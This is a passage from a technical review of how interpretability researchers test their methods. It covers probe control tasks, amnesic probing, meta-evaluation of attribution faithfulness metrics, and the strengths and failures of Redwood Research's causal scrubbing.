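| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The more complex probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but could memorize almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy, did not help. Selectivity also distinguished ELMo's second layer from the untrained network, which accuracy alone could barely do. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the second layer rely less on recognizing the word and more on what ELMo has learned from context.

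Other researchers agreed that probes needed a baseline but disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorization and hardly resembles language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which penalizes complicated probes without any tuning. Control tasks and comparisons with a random model can also give contradictory results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that queries the language model with a prompt. It looked the most selective in comparisons with a random model but the least selective on a control task, where it scored 74.48%.

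Control tasks have nevertheless become routine. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes in general. Researchers also adapt control tasks to test for shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe might learn only the position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

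### Removing a property from the activations

A selective probe still leaves open whether the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this by erasing the property and watching what the model did:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier relied on.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does little better than always guessing the most common label.
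4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

The researchers erased each property using an existing technique called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random. They concluded that the model used a property only if erasing it did more damage than deleting the random directions. They applied the test to the last layer of BERT. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly because it could see them in the input.

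| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after erasure (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start and end of phrases quite well, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample for judging a correlation. Part of speech seemed to matter. When the team masked the words and erased part-of-speech information, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate",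 "say" and "final".

The test's weakness was that INLP deleted so much. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and losing that many dimensions of any kind would hurt a model's performance. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the six cases. With INLP, random deletion did more damage than erasure in two of them. For detailed parts of speech, BERT got 14.6% of words right after erasure and 4.9% after random deletion, so by the test's rule there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

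Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise techniques. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. When mean projection erased detailed parts of speech, BERT got 65.4% of words right, compared with 93.9% after random deletion. With LEACE, the figures were 71.0% and 94.0%. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the 2020 figures suggested. The rerun did not cover phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

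INLP, the older technique, remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited it without mentioning either replacement. The replacements also share a limitation that Elazar and colleagues had pointed out for INLP. They remove only what a linear classifier can find, which may include features that merely tend to accompany the property. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed the information in the activations instead of only deleting it, to see whether the model's choice of verb form also changed.

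## 2020–2026: testing the metrics themselves

In the disputes described so far, critics usually found a flaw in one metric at a time. Other researchers looked for tests that would work on any metric, an approach Hedström and colleagues call meta-evaluation. The early tests checked only whether a metric's scores were consistent, because researchers had no correct explanations to check the scores against. Later, researchers tried to supply explanations whose quality they knew in advance.

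### Consistency between images

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and made five maps for each of the 10,000 test pictures, four with attribution methods and one with an edge detector. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 pixels, and with a metric called faithfulness, which correlates each pixel's score with the fall in output when that pixel alone is removed. They ran both metrics twice, once replacing pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

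The statistic α measures how far different images agree on the ranking of methods. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first. It was that high partly because the edge detector ranked near the bottom on most images. Without the edge detector, α fell to 0.37 when the average colour replaced the removed pixels and 0.13 when random colours did.

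An average can be dependable even when α is low, and the AOPC averages over all pictures had very narrow margins of error. But the average ranking of the methods changed with the replacement colour. Gradient times input came first with the average colour, while SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the pixels, came first with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the order of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and that painting over these areas removes little that a classifier could use.

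The edge detector's success is the most damaging result in the paper, because an edge detector does not use the network. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one task, so they conclude only that such metrics can be unreliable.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a tool that scores a metric's consistency. It disturbs either the picture or the network's weights, then recomputes the explanation and the metric's score for it. The metric's scores should hardly move after a minor disturbance, which leaves the network's prediction unchanged, but should get worse after a disruptive one, which changes the prediction. For pictures, minor noise changes each pixel by at most 0.001, and disruptive noise by up to 1.

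The final score is the average of four quantities, each between 0 and 1. The table shows these quantities for two metrics on ImageNet when MetaQuantus perturbs the images. Pixel flipping is the original deletion test. Faithfulness correlation compares the total attribution score of a random set of pixels with the drop in the model's output when those pixels are replaced.

| Quantity | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation |
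|---|---|---|
| Similarity of scores after minor disturbance (average p-value) | 0.515 | 0.497 |
| Difference in scores after disruption (1 − average p-value) | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Share of ranks unchanged after minor disturbance | 0.719 | 0.329 |
| Share of scores that got worse after disruption | 0.863 | 0.546 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.490 |

With the results for disturbed weights included, pixel flipping averaged 0.698, the highest of the ten metrics tested, and faithfulness correlation averaged 0.480, the lowest. The experiment ranked three explanation methods, and two random rankings of three items agree on a third of the positions on average. The third row therefore shows that faithfulness correlation reproduced its own ranking no better than chance after a disturbance too small to change the prediction. Some of this instability may come from the metric's random choice of pixels.

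The pointing game had the opposite problem. Its score got worse in only 2.6% of cases after the pictures were disrupted. Hedström and colleagues suspect this is because the outlined objects are so large that almost any map scores a hit.

If two sets of scores differ only by chance, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric with only random variation would therefore score about 0.5 in the first row, as most of the ten did.

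MetaQuantus's treatment of disruption is more debatable. It computes a new explanation for the disrupted image or network, and a faithful method should explain that case as accurately as the original. A valid faithfulness score would therefore not need to fall. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric need not be valid. Their experiments cover only image classification, though researchers have since audited benchmarks for sparse autoencoders.

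### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

Anyone who runs a deletion test has to decide how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with and whether to normalize the map first. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* how a researcher could use this freedom to decide which method scores best. The table gives the area under the deletion curve on MNIST, where lower is better. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that needs no access to the network's internals.

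| Method | Pixels replaced with noise | Pixels replaced with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Both replacements are common in published work, but switching from noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first.

They then searched 18 combinations of ordinary settings for the one that most favoured a chosen method over the other two. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On MNIST they could do this for LRP and gradients, but not for KernelSHAP. On ImageNet, gradients stayed first whichever method the search favoured, although that test used only 100 pictures. An author can do a small version of this search without cheating, by trying a few settings and keeping the one that gives a sensible-looking result.

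As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every setting and averages the ranks. Across the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41, where 0 is best. Gradients came last even though they had ranked first at the default settings on three of the datasets. The ranks also varied a lot between settings, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. Averaging makes it harder to favor a method by picking one convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to average, and Wickstrøm and colleagues concede that a poor selection could make manipulation easier.

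### Diagnosticity

A consistent metric can be consistently wrong, so other researchers looked for pairs of explanations in which one was known to be worse. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a contradiction. For one film review, sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four. A metric that counts how many words must go before the classifier changes its answer ranked it first. To decide between such metrics, they defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as

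D(F) = P( F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

They noted the paradox in this definition: it needs pairs whose order is known, and the order is what the metrics disagree about. Their solution was to make v almost certainly worse:

1. Pick a text at random and one of six explanation methods.
2. Use the method to produce explanation u.
3. Produce v by giving every word a random score.
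4. Record whether the metric scores u better than v, and repeat.

The estimate of diagnosticity is provably off by less than ε if each pair has a probability of less than ε of being in the wrong order. Across three datasets and two types of classifier, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than four other metrics and needed fewer runs of the model. The metrics based on whether the prediction flips did worst.

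The proof is sound, but nobody knows how large ε is. Chan and colleagues assume that real methods nearly always beat random scores, but in image classification Samek and colleagues had found gradient maps that did worse than a random order. Two of the six methods work by deleting words, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, which may give those metrics an advantage. People want a metric for choosing between two real explanations, which is harder than telling a real one from a random one.

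A metric's diagnosticity has not been stable either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measured a diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalized form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which account for the size of each word's importance score, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Random guessing would get 0.5 if there were no ties. The results varied more between tasks than between explanation methods, and the metrics still ranked the methods differently.

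### Causal diagnosticity

Large language models can also explain their answers in sentences, either afterward or in a chain of thought beforehand. Random scores don't help test metrics for these explanations, because a metric might reject random text just for being nonsense. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead made the unfaithful explanation by editing the model.

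Causal diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs, one faithful and one unfaithful, in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. For example, one copy of a model is given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

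The main experiments put the false facts in the prompt and used two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows three of the metrics for chains of thought. Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, which should change the prediction. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should leave the prediction unchanged. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation.

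| Task and model | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, Qwen | 0.824 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Facts, Gemma | 0.280 | 0.563 | 0.598 |
| Analogies, Qwen | 0.554 | 0.561 | 0.318 |
| Analogies, Gemma | 0.551 | 0.509 | 0.939 |
| Counting objects, Qwen | 0.432 | 0.609 | 0.539 |
| Counting objects, Gemma | 0.266 | 0.581 | 0.506 |
| Multi-step questions, Qwen | 0.515 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
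| Multi-step questions, Gemma | 0.470 | 0.535 | 0.540 |

No metric was significantly better than chance (0.5) in all eight rows. Paraphrasing came closest, significantly beating chance in five, but never by much. Filler Tokens did very well on facts with one model and badly with the other. Tests of some of the metrics on Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no steady improvement with size.

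Some metrics scored close to zero because they rarely separate the two explanations, not because they rank the wrong one higher. Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, never scored above 0.08. It usually gives both explanations the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. When they replaced the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens with one that measures the size of the change, its score on facts rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

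The method also depends on the edit working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing which explanation was more predictable under the edited model. The matching explanation nearly always was for facts, but less than half the time for analogies. The analogy results are therefore hard to interpret, including the 0.939 for CC-SHAP. The modest scores on facts are better evidence against the metrics.

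*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked its own chain-of-thought metrics against an outside criterion, the order of two models already known from labels of what they verbalize. The difference between the models was statistically significant on every metric, but one metric, which measures whether the reasoning is necessary, put them in the wrong order. The paper made its gradient-based metrics the primary measure and kept the others as supplementary checks.

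### AttributionLab

The most direct way to know the correct explanation is to build the network by hand. Designing only the data is not enough. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) described a network that was meant to use objects at both the centre and the edge of a picture. It reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge, so they set every weight themselves.

Their main network names the most common foreground colour in a picture. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and its first part detects exact colours. For a target colour (R, G, B) and a pixel (r, g, b), the detector computes

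C = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

where each I is 1 if the two values match and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Three matches give 1 and anything less gives 0. The rest of the network counts the detected pixels, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters, and all of them matter equally.

Zhang and colleagues also built a second version to imitate distribution shift. It has extra channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the count through random connections, so unfamiliar colours produce unpredictable outputs. For each version, they ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the correct pixels, then compared this ranking with those produced by three metrics. The third metric, Sensitivity-N, is similar to faithfulness correlation. The table gives the rank correlations.

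| Metric | Without the extra channels | With the extra channels |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The two versions differ only in how they react to unfamiliar colours, so this experiment isolates the effect of distribution shift, which the earlier comparisons of deletion and insertion could not do. Distribution shift harmed insertion most, as researchers who preferred deletion had argued it would. But insertion agreed only moderately with the correct ranking even without distribution shift, so the shift explains only part of the problem.

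The choice of reference point mattered too. Zhang and colleagues failed a method if its maps scored below 0.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Integrated Gradients passed when its reference was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), though most people would barely notice the difference between the two colours on a screen.

### Whether several metrics can be right

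These tests all treat disagreement as a sign that some metric is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues, who trace it instead to different readings of what an explanation claims, write a metric as

faithfulness(e) = A over comparisons ω of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

where e is the explanation and s the model's score. The formula has three components:

- the comparisons ω, meaning the altered inputs that the metric sets against the original
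- the assessment rule ℓ, which says what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation A, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

AOPC and comprehensiveness, for example, use the same assessment rule, a fall in the output, but different comparisons. Faithfulness correlation also differs in its aggregation, using a correlation instead of an average.

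Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations, each metric gives a strictly better score to a different explanation. The three-feature model from the section on deletion curves shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Its output is 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4 × c, all features start at 1, and removing one sets it to 0. One explanation names only a and the other names only c.

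| Metric | Comparison | Names a | Names c | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Keep only the named feature | 0.4 | 0.6 | a |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Remove only the named feature | 0 | 0.4 | c |

Both metrics are correct about the model. Feature a alone supports more of the output than c alone, and the output depends on c but not on a when b is present. Which explanation is more faithful depends on whether listing "a" was meant to claim support or dependence, which a bare list of features doesn't specify.

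Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness incompletely specified. An accurate explanation has to match the model's behaviour, but that requirement doesn't determine what the explanation claims about the behaviour. Each of the eight metrics they rewrote ranked explanations exactly as it had before, so the differences between the metrics can't be errors in measuring a single quantity.

They also deny that the eight metrics rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, since all of them score an explanation by the model's outputs. This part of the argument is weaker, because the form admits only metrics that work this way. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and it would exclude a metric that checks the model's intermediate steps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness requires. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about those steps disagrees about the concept itself, so no choice of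 comparisons would satisfy them.

If several metrics are legitimate, the user needs a reason to choose one. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed selecting these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

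The notice should show applicants where they fell short, so the reference profile should probably be near the approval threshold. One of the regulator's example methods also supports this choice, since it compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its illustration used one at the favourable 75th percentile of each factor.

Effects that depend on a combination of factors are harder to handle. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor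 in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Features a and b have the same relationship in the three-feature model. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat combined effects, so even detailed rules and a clear purpose narrow the choice of metric but do not settle it.

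### The regress

Every test of a metric relies on its own assumption about which explanations are better. Diagnosticity assumes that real methods beat random scores, and MetaQuantus assumes that explanations get worse after a disruption. A sceptic can ask for a test of either assumption, but that test would need an assumption too, and so on.

The regress does little harm if each new assumption is easier to accept than the claim under test. Few people would dispute that an edge detector explains nothing about a network, so a metric that ranks it among the best methods is discredited. Hand-built networks are the strongest answer to the regress because their weights show which pixels affect the output, and no other metric has to confirm it. A single hand-built network can also disprove the claim that a method or metric works for all networks of its type, if the method or metric fails on it.

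But the three-feature model is also built by hand, and knowing its whole formula does not settle whether an explanation should name a or c. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making every relevant pixel count equally, so explanations based on support and on dependence would pick out the same pixels. In trained networks, which have many redundant and interacting features, the two kinds of explanation can pick out different features.

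It is also unclear how far results from built networks apply to trained ones, since Tomsett and colleagues' results from very simple models did not carry over to complex ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They also compared the attribution methods on a trained VGG16, but only through example maps, and they could not check insertion or deletion there because they had no correct ranking. Zaman and Srivastava's edited models are a compromise, since they are trained language models but the researcher knows only the one fact that was changed. On the analogy task, even that knowledge was doubtful.

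## 2022–2023: causal scrubbing and its limits

In 2022, mechanistic interpretability researchers had no standard way to test their claims about the steps inside a network. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues objected in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that each paper relied on its own ad hoc tests. One study of where GPT-2 stores facts replaced some activations and checked that the model then behaved as if a different fact were true. Another, on attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences, offered six lines of evidence. Readers had to understand the model and the explanation well enough to judge whether such evidence was sufficient.

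Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, published the final version of *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022. Redwood wanted a procedure that would turn almost any explanation of a network's internals into a test with a single score. It hoped this would let larger teams study larger models without relying on each researcher's judgment.

### How a hypothesis determines the swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts: a diagram of the model's components, a simpler diagram of what some of them supposedly compute, and a mapping from the second diagram to the first. In one of Redwood's examples, a model receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D checks whether at least one of these conditions holds, and neither C nor the third number matters.

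If the hypothesis is right, some activations should be interchangeable. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on the second input should work equally well when the model processes the first. The same swap is not valid for B under the hypothesis, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. C can take its activation from any input.

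Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

1. Draw a reference input at random.
2. Start at the model's output and list the components that feed into it.
3. For each component that has a role in the hypothesis, draw a new input on which the hypothesized feature has the same value.
4. For the components that have no role, use their activations on a random input.
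5. Work backwards through the components from step 3 in the same way, until every path reaches the input.
6. Compute the output, score it against the reference input's label, and average over many repetitions.

Causal scrubbing gives each path through the model its own inputs, so a single run can combine many different inputs. One of Redwood's hypotheses used up to 51. In the worst case, the compute required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

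Earlier studies had usually ablated a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood objected that this tests whether the model can do without the component, when the claim is only that the component carries no relevant information. Zeros and averages can also cause distribution shift by putting the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Resampling ablation, which takes the value from another input, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because activations that each occur in normal use may never occur together.

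The score compares three average losses, where a lower loss means better performance:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is a baseline, usually the loss when the labels are shuffled so that they are unrelated to the model's outputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. The score can also be negative or above 100%.

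### A model whose parts cancel

Suppose a model outputs A + B, where A = x₁ + x₂ and B = −x₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is x₁ and the loss is the squared error. The x₂ terms cancel, so the intact model has a loss of 0. With shuffled labels, the output is wrong by 2 half the time, which gives an average loss of 2.

In the table, x₂′ and x₂″ come from two different random inputs.

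| Hypothesis | Output after the swaps | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carries only x₁, and B carries nothing | x₁ + x₂′ − x₂″ | 2 | 0% |
| A and B are one unit that carries x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 100% |
| A carries x₁ and x₂, and B carries x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 100% |

The first hypothesis is false, because A also carries x₂ and the model needs B to cancel it. It should therefore score below 100%, but 0% is too low. The hypothesis is right that A is the only source of x₁, yet it scores no better than the claim that the output is unrelated to the input. A model that always output 0 would have a loss of 1, or 50% on this scale. The swaps also produce outputs of 3 and −3, which the intact model never gives.

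The second hypothesis is true, and its score of 100% shows that A and B together provide x₁. The score does not show how they do so, since a model with A = x₁ and B = 0 would pass the same test. The third hypothesis adds a description of the cancellation but gets the same score, so the score alone gives a researcher no reason to prefer it.

### Results on induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. For example, after a text has mentioned "Dursley", it helps the model complete "Durs" with "ley". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and predicts the token there, "ley".

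An attention head does this by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copying a value from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the tokens, and the key comes from the head that attends to the previous token.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested this account on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each, using tokens after which induction tends to help. Running the induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the loss recovered as a percentage of this gap, first for each of the account's three parts alone and then for all three together.

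| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Plus information from the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Plus four first-layer heads left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Three of those heads simplified, the fourth averaged again | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Plus a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

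The test helped the team find details that the standard account had left out, such as the induction heads firing more strongly when several tokens in a row matched. But the highest score, 91%, came from leaving four heads intact without explaining what they do. The team preferred the later versions because they made more specific claims, so it was not simply maximizing the score. When the team asked some of the researchers behind the original induction-head study to guess the result for the standard account, their answers were roughly right.

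### Results on the bracket classifier

The second model was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, with 99.99% accuracy. Redwood's hypothesis had three claims:

- Two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
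- The first two heads rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening brackets.
- The third head checks the nesting depth at each position separately.

Redwood Research reported recovering 88% of the loss for the first and second claims together, 84% for the first and third, and 72% for all three. It concluded that the hypothesis was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways.

These percentages look better than they are because the baseline is very easy to beat. The classifier was so confident that shuffling the labels raised its loss to 4.30. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a classifier that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573, or about 87% on the same scale, compared with 1.22 for the complete hypothesis. Redwood's researchers later agreed that they should have reported this comparison, but noted that the scrubbed model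 is still very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expected it to beat the constant answer easily after recalibration, but did not report a test of this.

The two experiments also used different baselines, so their scores are not comparable. The 35% score for induction corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, and the score would have been higher with shuffled labels as the baseline.

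### False hypotheses that pass

A false hypothesis can score above 100% if B in the two-part model is x₂ instead of −x₂. The output is then x₁ + 2x₂, and the intact model has a loss of 4. Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 6. Under the hypothesis that A carries only x₁ and B carries nothing, the output becomes x₁ + x₂′ + x₂″, with a loss of only 2 and a score of 200%. The loss falls because the two errors always add up in the intact model but cancel half the time after the swaps.

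Redwood Research found the same effect with the bracket classifier. When it split one head's input into pieces and drew each piece from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy. Redwood also warned about components that work against the correct answer, such as some heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit. An explanation that leaves them out can seem to account for all of the model's performance because it overestimates how much the other components contribute.

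Another group, using software and computing resources from Redwood, tried causal scrubbing on small graphs whose workings it knew. In one case, the task was to add three digits and a fourth number that was either 1 or −1. The graph always output the correct sum plus 2. The group tested the false hypothesis that the last number did not matter. Swapping that number left the error at 2 half the time, reduced it to 0 a quarter of the time and raised it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss.

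Comparing the outputs before and after the swaps, instead of the average losses, would have exposed this error. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had considered such a comparison but preferred the average, because otherwise an explanation would also have to account for random noise in the model's behaviour. Their choice is reasonable for explaining why a model does well on average, but it is a weakness when the aim is to predict what the model will do with a particular input.

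Redwood's researchers constructed a more extreme case themselves. A model must name the last bit of a code that it cannot compute. In easy rounds it guesses, because the penalty for a mistake is small. In hard rounds a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model declines to answer and gets 0. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model answers correctly in hard rounds. Half of the swaps for a hard round then come from easy rounds in which the model happened to guess the required bit. The scrubbed model averages 5 points in hard rounds, because the choice of swaps supplies the answers.

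Redwood Research's general reply was that no practical test could be expected to catch every false explanation. It regarded interpretability, unlike mathematical proof, as a kind of reasoning in which a later argument can overturn an earlier one.

### Hypotheses that permit the same swaps

Causal scrubbing tests only a hypothesis's claims about which inputs are equivalent. For positive numbers, "x is greater than y" and "1/x is less than 1/y" divide the inputs the same way, so they permit the same swaps and get the same score. Likewise, testing a hypothesis that treats sorting a list as a single step cannot show which sorting method the model uses, though testing one that breaks the method into steps might.

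The same problem arises when two features always occur together in the data. Redwood Research acknowledged that the test would not reveal the error if a researcher mistook a detector of one for a detector of the other. It described this as a common way for an explanation to be partly correct, and thought its importance depends on how much reliability a user needs. Inputs with only one of the features would distinguish the two detectors, but causal scrubbing takes its swaps from the given dataset, which contains no such inputs.

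When hypotheses did permit different swaps, the score could be informative. The group that worked with known graphs also built a graph that added four digits in a fixed order, and tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, and the loss generally increased with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

### The hypothesis that everything matters

The simplest way to get a perfect score is to claim that every component, and all the information in it, matters. No two different inputs are then equivalent, so no swap can lower the model's performance. Evan Hubinger raised this objection in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), while considering how AI companies might prove that they understand their models. A company could pass a test based on causal scrubbing without understanding anything. Hubinger also worried that an average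 over a fixed set of inputs would be a poor measure of rare but dangerous failures.

In the discussion below Hubinger's post, Redwood replied that it was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations, measuring size by how many dimensions of the model's activations an explanation used. The penalty discourages the trivial hypothesis, but someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller explanation.

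This weakness arises because causal scrubbing tests only changes that should make no difference. A reader asked whether researchers could also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour and check that they do. Redwood Research thought this might be a good idea, but warned that such swaps could put the model in such an unusual state that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Some related methods do make these swaps. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that each of the three methods it compared accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

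### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Redwood proposed using an adversary, either a person or an algorithm, to catch hypotheses that leave something out. The adversary adds details to the hypothesis, and causal scrubbing then makes only the swaps that are consistent with both the original and the additions. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis was missing something important.

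In the model with B = x₂, the adversary could require A and B to take x₂ from the same input. The output would then be x₁ + 2x₂′, the loss would return to 4, and the score would drop from 200% to 100%. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the type of round matters. Hard rounds would then be interchangeable only with other hard rounds, and the average score in them would fall back to 0.

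Redwood's researchers later discussed a version in which the adversary picks the most damaging swaps the hypothesis permits. In the addition example, always changing the last number to 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and expose the false hypothesis.

Redwood Research thought an adversarial test was fairly likely to solve the gaps in causal scrubbing, but in 2022 the test was still a proposal. An adversary cannot help with the trivial hypothesis, because that hypothesis permits no harmful swaps. Redwood also had no solution for cases where the adversary's diagram of the model's computation is incompatible with the original one.

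### Use after 2023

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of Redwood Research's post, wrote in a later comment on it that Redwood had expected causal scrubbing to become a big part of its interpretability work, but gave up that work a few months later, partly because of the results. In Shlegeris's view, the main contribution was negative: induction heads turned out to be less simple than many people had claimed, and the results for GPT-2's name-completion circuit were mediocre.

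Shlegeris suspects that few others adopted causal scrubbing because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, and thinks the field was not very interested in checking whether its explanations were faithful. But researchers had a better reason to hesitate, because the scores were hard to interpret. Shlegeris had admitted in an earlier comment, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A low score could mean that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but lacked some minor details.

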